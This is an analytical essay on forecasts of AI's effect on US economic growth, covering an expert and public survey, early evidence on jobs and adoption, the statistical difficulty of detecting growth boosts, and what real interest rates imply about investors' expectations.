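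To get the missing probabilities, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents needed eight hours on average. They gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy both without assuming a scenario and under each one. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability. The scenarios, like LEAP's, don't cover adoption.

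The table gives the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

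The economists gave slow progress a 39% chance on average, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. Weighting those by the probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast, so their answers are consistent.

The economists' ranges are more informative than their central forecasts. The median economist saw a 10% chance that growth would be at least 4.0% a year in the period to 2030, and a 10% chance of at least 7% in the period to 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a newsletter summary of the survey, Klement mistook central forecasts for upper limits when he wrote that nobody apart from industry insiders expected growth above 4%, even with rapid progress. The public's median forecast for 2050 was 4.5%, and every group gave growth above 4% at least a 10%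 chance.

Most of the economists are skeptical about AI's economic impact rather than its capabilities. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16% of the variation in the economists' 2030 growth forecasts, while disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%. Almost all the rest came from the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. The 16% may be slightly too high, because two economists could interpret "rapid" differently. The reason economists most often gave for modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents.

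The forecasts may be too cautious. The survey prominently displayed past growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on it. Only about 3% of the invited AI specialists and economists completed the survey. Weighting the economists' responses by experience and region hardly changed the results, but this weighting has the same limits as LEAP's.

Karger and colleagues compared the economists' growth forecast of 2.5% for 2025 to 2029 with nine forecasts from government bodies and private firms. Eight were lower, between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was higher, at 2.8%. For the late 2040s, two long-run baselines had growth of 1.3% and 1.6%. The Congressional Budget Office, which assumes that current laws stay in force, projects TFP growth of 0.8% a year for 2025 to 2029, while the economists expected 1.2%. The OECD, an organization of mostly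 rich countries, has estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to yearly labor productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. An estimate like the OECD's is a better guide to what officials think about AI than a general growth baseline, which also reflects aging, immigration and trade.

### Growth, jobs and adoption so far

US growth averaged 2.4% over the five years to 2025, and TFP growth was close to 1%. Neither figure looks unusual.

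The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the gap between these young workers and their peers was 19%. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was largely unrelated to whether a worker's own firm had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. As Karger and colleagues note, Gimbel and others found that the overall mix of occupations had been broadly stable. These results don't support Dario Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, though that period doesn't end until 2030. The median economist expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6%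 with rapid AI progress.

Firms are adopting AI faster than growth figures suggest. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. By the end of 2029, the share will be about 42% if it keeps rising in a straight line, or about 50% if the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at their recent rate. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

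Economists may have underestimated how much people will use AI at work. Their median forecast was that AI would assist 10.1% of work hours in 2030. Todd put the share at 5.7% at the end of 2025, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. If the measures are comparable, the share would pass the 2030 forecast after two more years at that pace.

Greater use of AI doesn't necessarily lead to much more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software development, where AI tools have spread especially fast. As MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

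For example, suppose writing code takes 36% of the effort behind a release, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the effort per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was. The same staff can then make 30% more releases. Even if coding took no effort, they could make only 56% more. To exceed that, they would have to speed up the other steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of reorganization to take decades.

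The outcomes so far fit the economists' central forecasts and count against anyone who expected AI to have visibly raised national growth by now. They also fit impact skepticism better than capability skepticism, since people are using AI heavily without comparable gains in final output. But they can't show whether Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year is more accurate than the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3.

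### Why a lag looks like no effect

Hanania calls the lack of disruption puzzling given how much AI has improved. But economic data would look much the same at this stage whether AI had no effect on growth, a small effect, or a large but delayed one.

Growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. If those reasons produce a standard deviation of two percentage points, the average over *n* years has a standard deviation of 2/√*n*. For a boost of *d* points to be twice as large as that noise,

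n = (4/d)²

| Boost to yearly growth | Years before it stands out |
|---|---|
| 0.07 points | About 3,300 |
| 0.5 points | 64 |
| 1 point | 16 |
| 3 points | About 2 |

The calculation makes GDP data look more informative than they are, because it assumes that we know how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Even with that assumption, we could detect a boost to growth of three percentage points fairly soon, but would need more than a decade of data to detect a boost of one point. Two years of ordinary growth are therefore decent evidence that AI isn't already adding three points, but almost no evidence about smaller effects.

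A delay makes the problem worse. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that earlier general-purpose technologies averaged 25 years of slow growth before they had profound effects on productivity. Sarma and colleagues list the "productivity J-curve" among the possible reasons AI's effects could be delayed. A firm that adopts a new technology first spends money on training, new software and redesigning its work. Statisticians record these costs at once but miss much of what the firm is building, so its measured productivity can fall before it rises.

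Anyone who expects a delay should say how long it will last and what will appear first. Someone who expects the gains by 2032 might predict that by 2028, software releases will start to catch up with coding activity and more than 37% of firms will report an effect on profits. An impact skeptic should predict that neither will happen. Readers could check both forecasts long before GDP figures could settle the disagreement.

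### What interest rates imply

Prices in financial markets also reflect a kind of forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, which should raise rates today as well.

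A post on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating it. Because investors have money at stake, their collective opinion is better evidence than a casual survey answer.

But a long-term interest rate has the same weakness as a central growth projection: a modest chance of a boom hardly affects it. Suppose an investor values an extra dollar half as much when she is twice as rich, and doesn't discount the future for any other reason. If she is sure that growth will be 2% a year, she will accept a real rate of 2% on a 30-year bond. The table shows the rate she will want if she thinks growth might be 10% a year instead.

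| Chance of 10% growth for 30 years | Real rate she will want |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

An investor buys a 30-year bond mainly for the futures without a boom, because those are the ones in which she will need the money. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would similarly add only about 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a transformation, but they can't show whether investors give it a 1% or a 10% chance.

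The main reply is that transformation need not raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the goods we already have would make an extra dollar less valuable later, as the argument for higher rates requires. But if AI produced things that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment for aging, people might save more now to afford them, which would push rates down. Some critics also doubt that people who feared extinction would spend their savings, since they would still need the money if everyone survived.

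Maresca's conclusion in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) is closer to that of Chow and colleagues. In his model, wealthier households will control more of the AI labor that replaces human workers, so people have a strong reason to build up wealth before AI arrives. He finds that interest rates rise substantially, even though the extra saving could have lowered them. The direction of the effect depends on the model, so an assessor should give low rates less weight than Chow and colleagues do. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because heavier government borrowing could cause one even if investors' views on AI hadn't changed.
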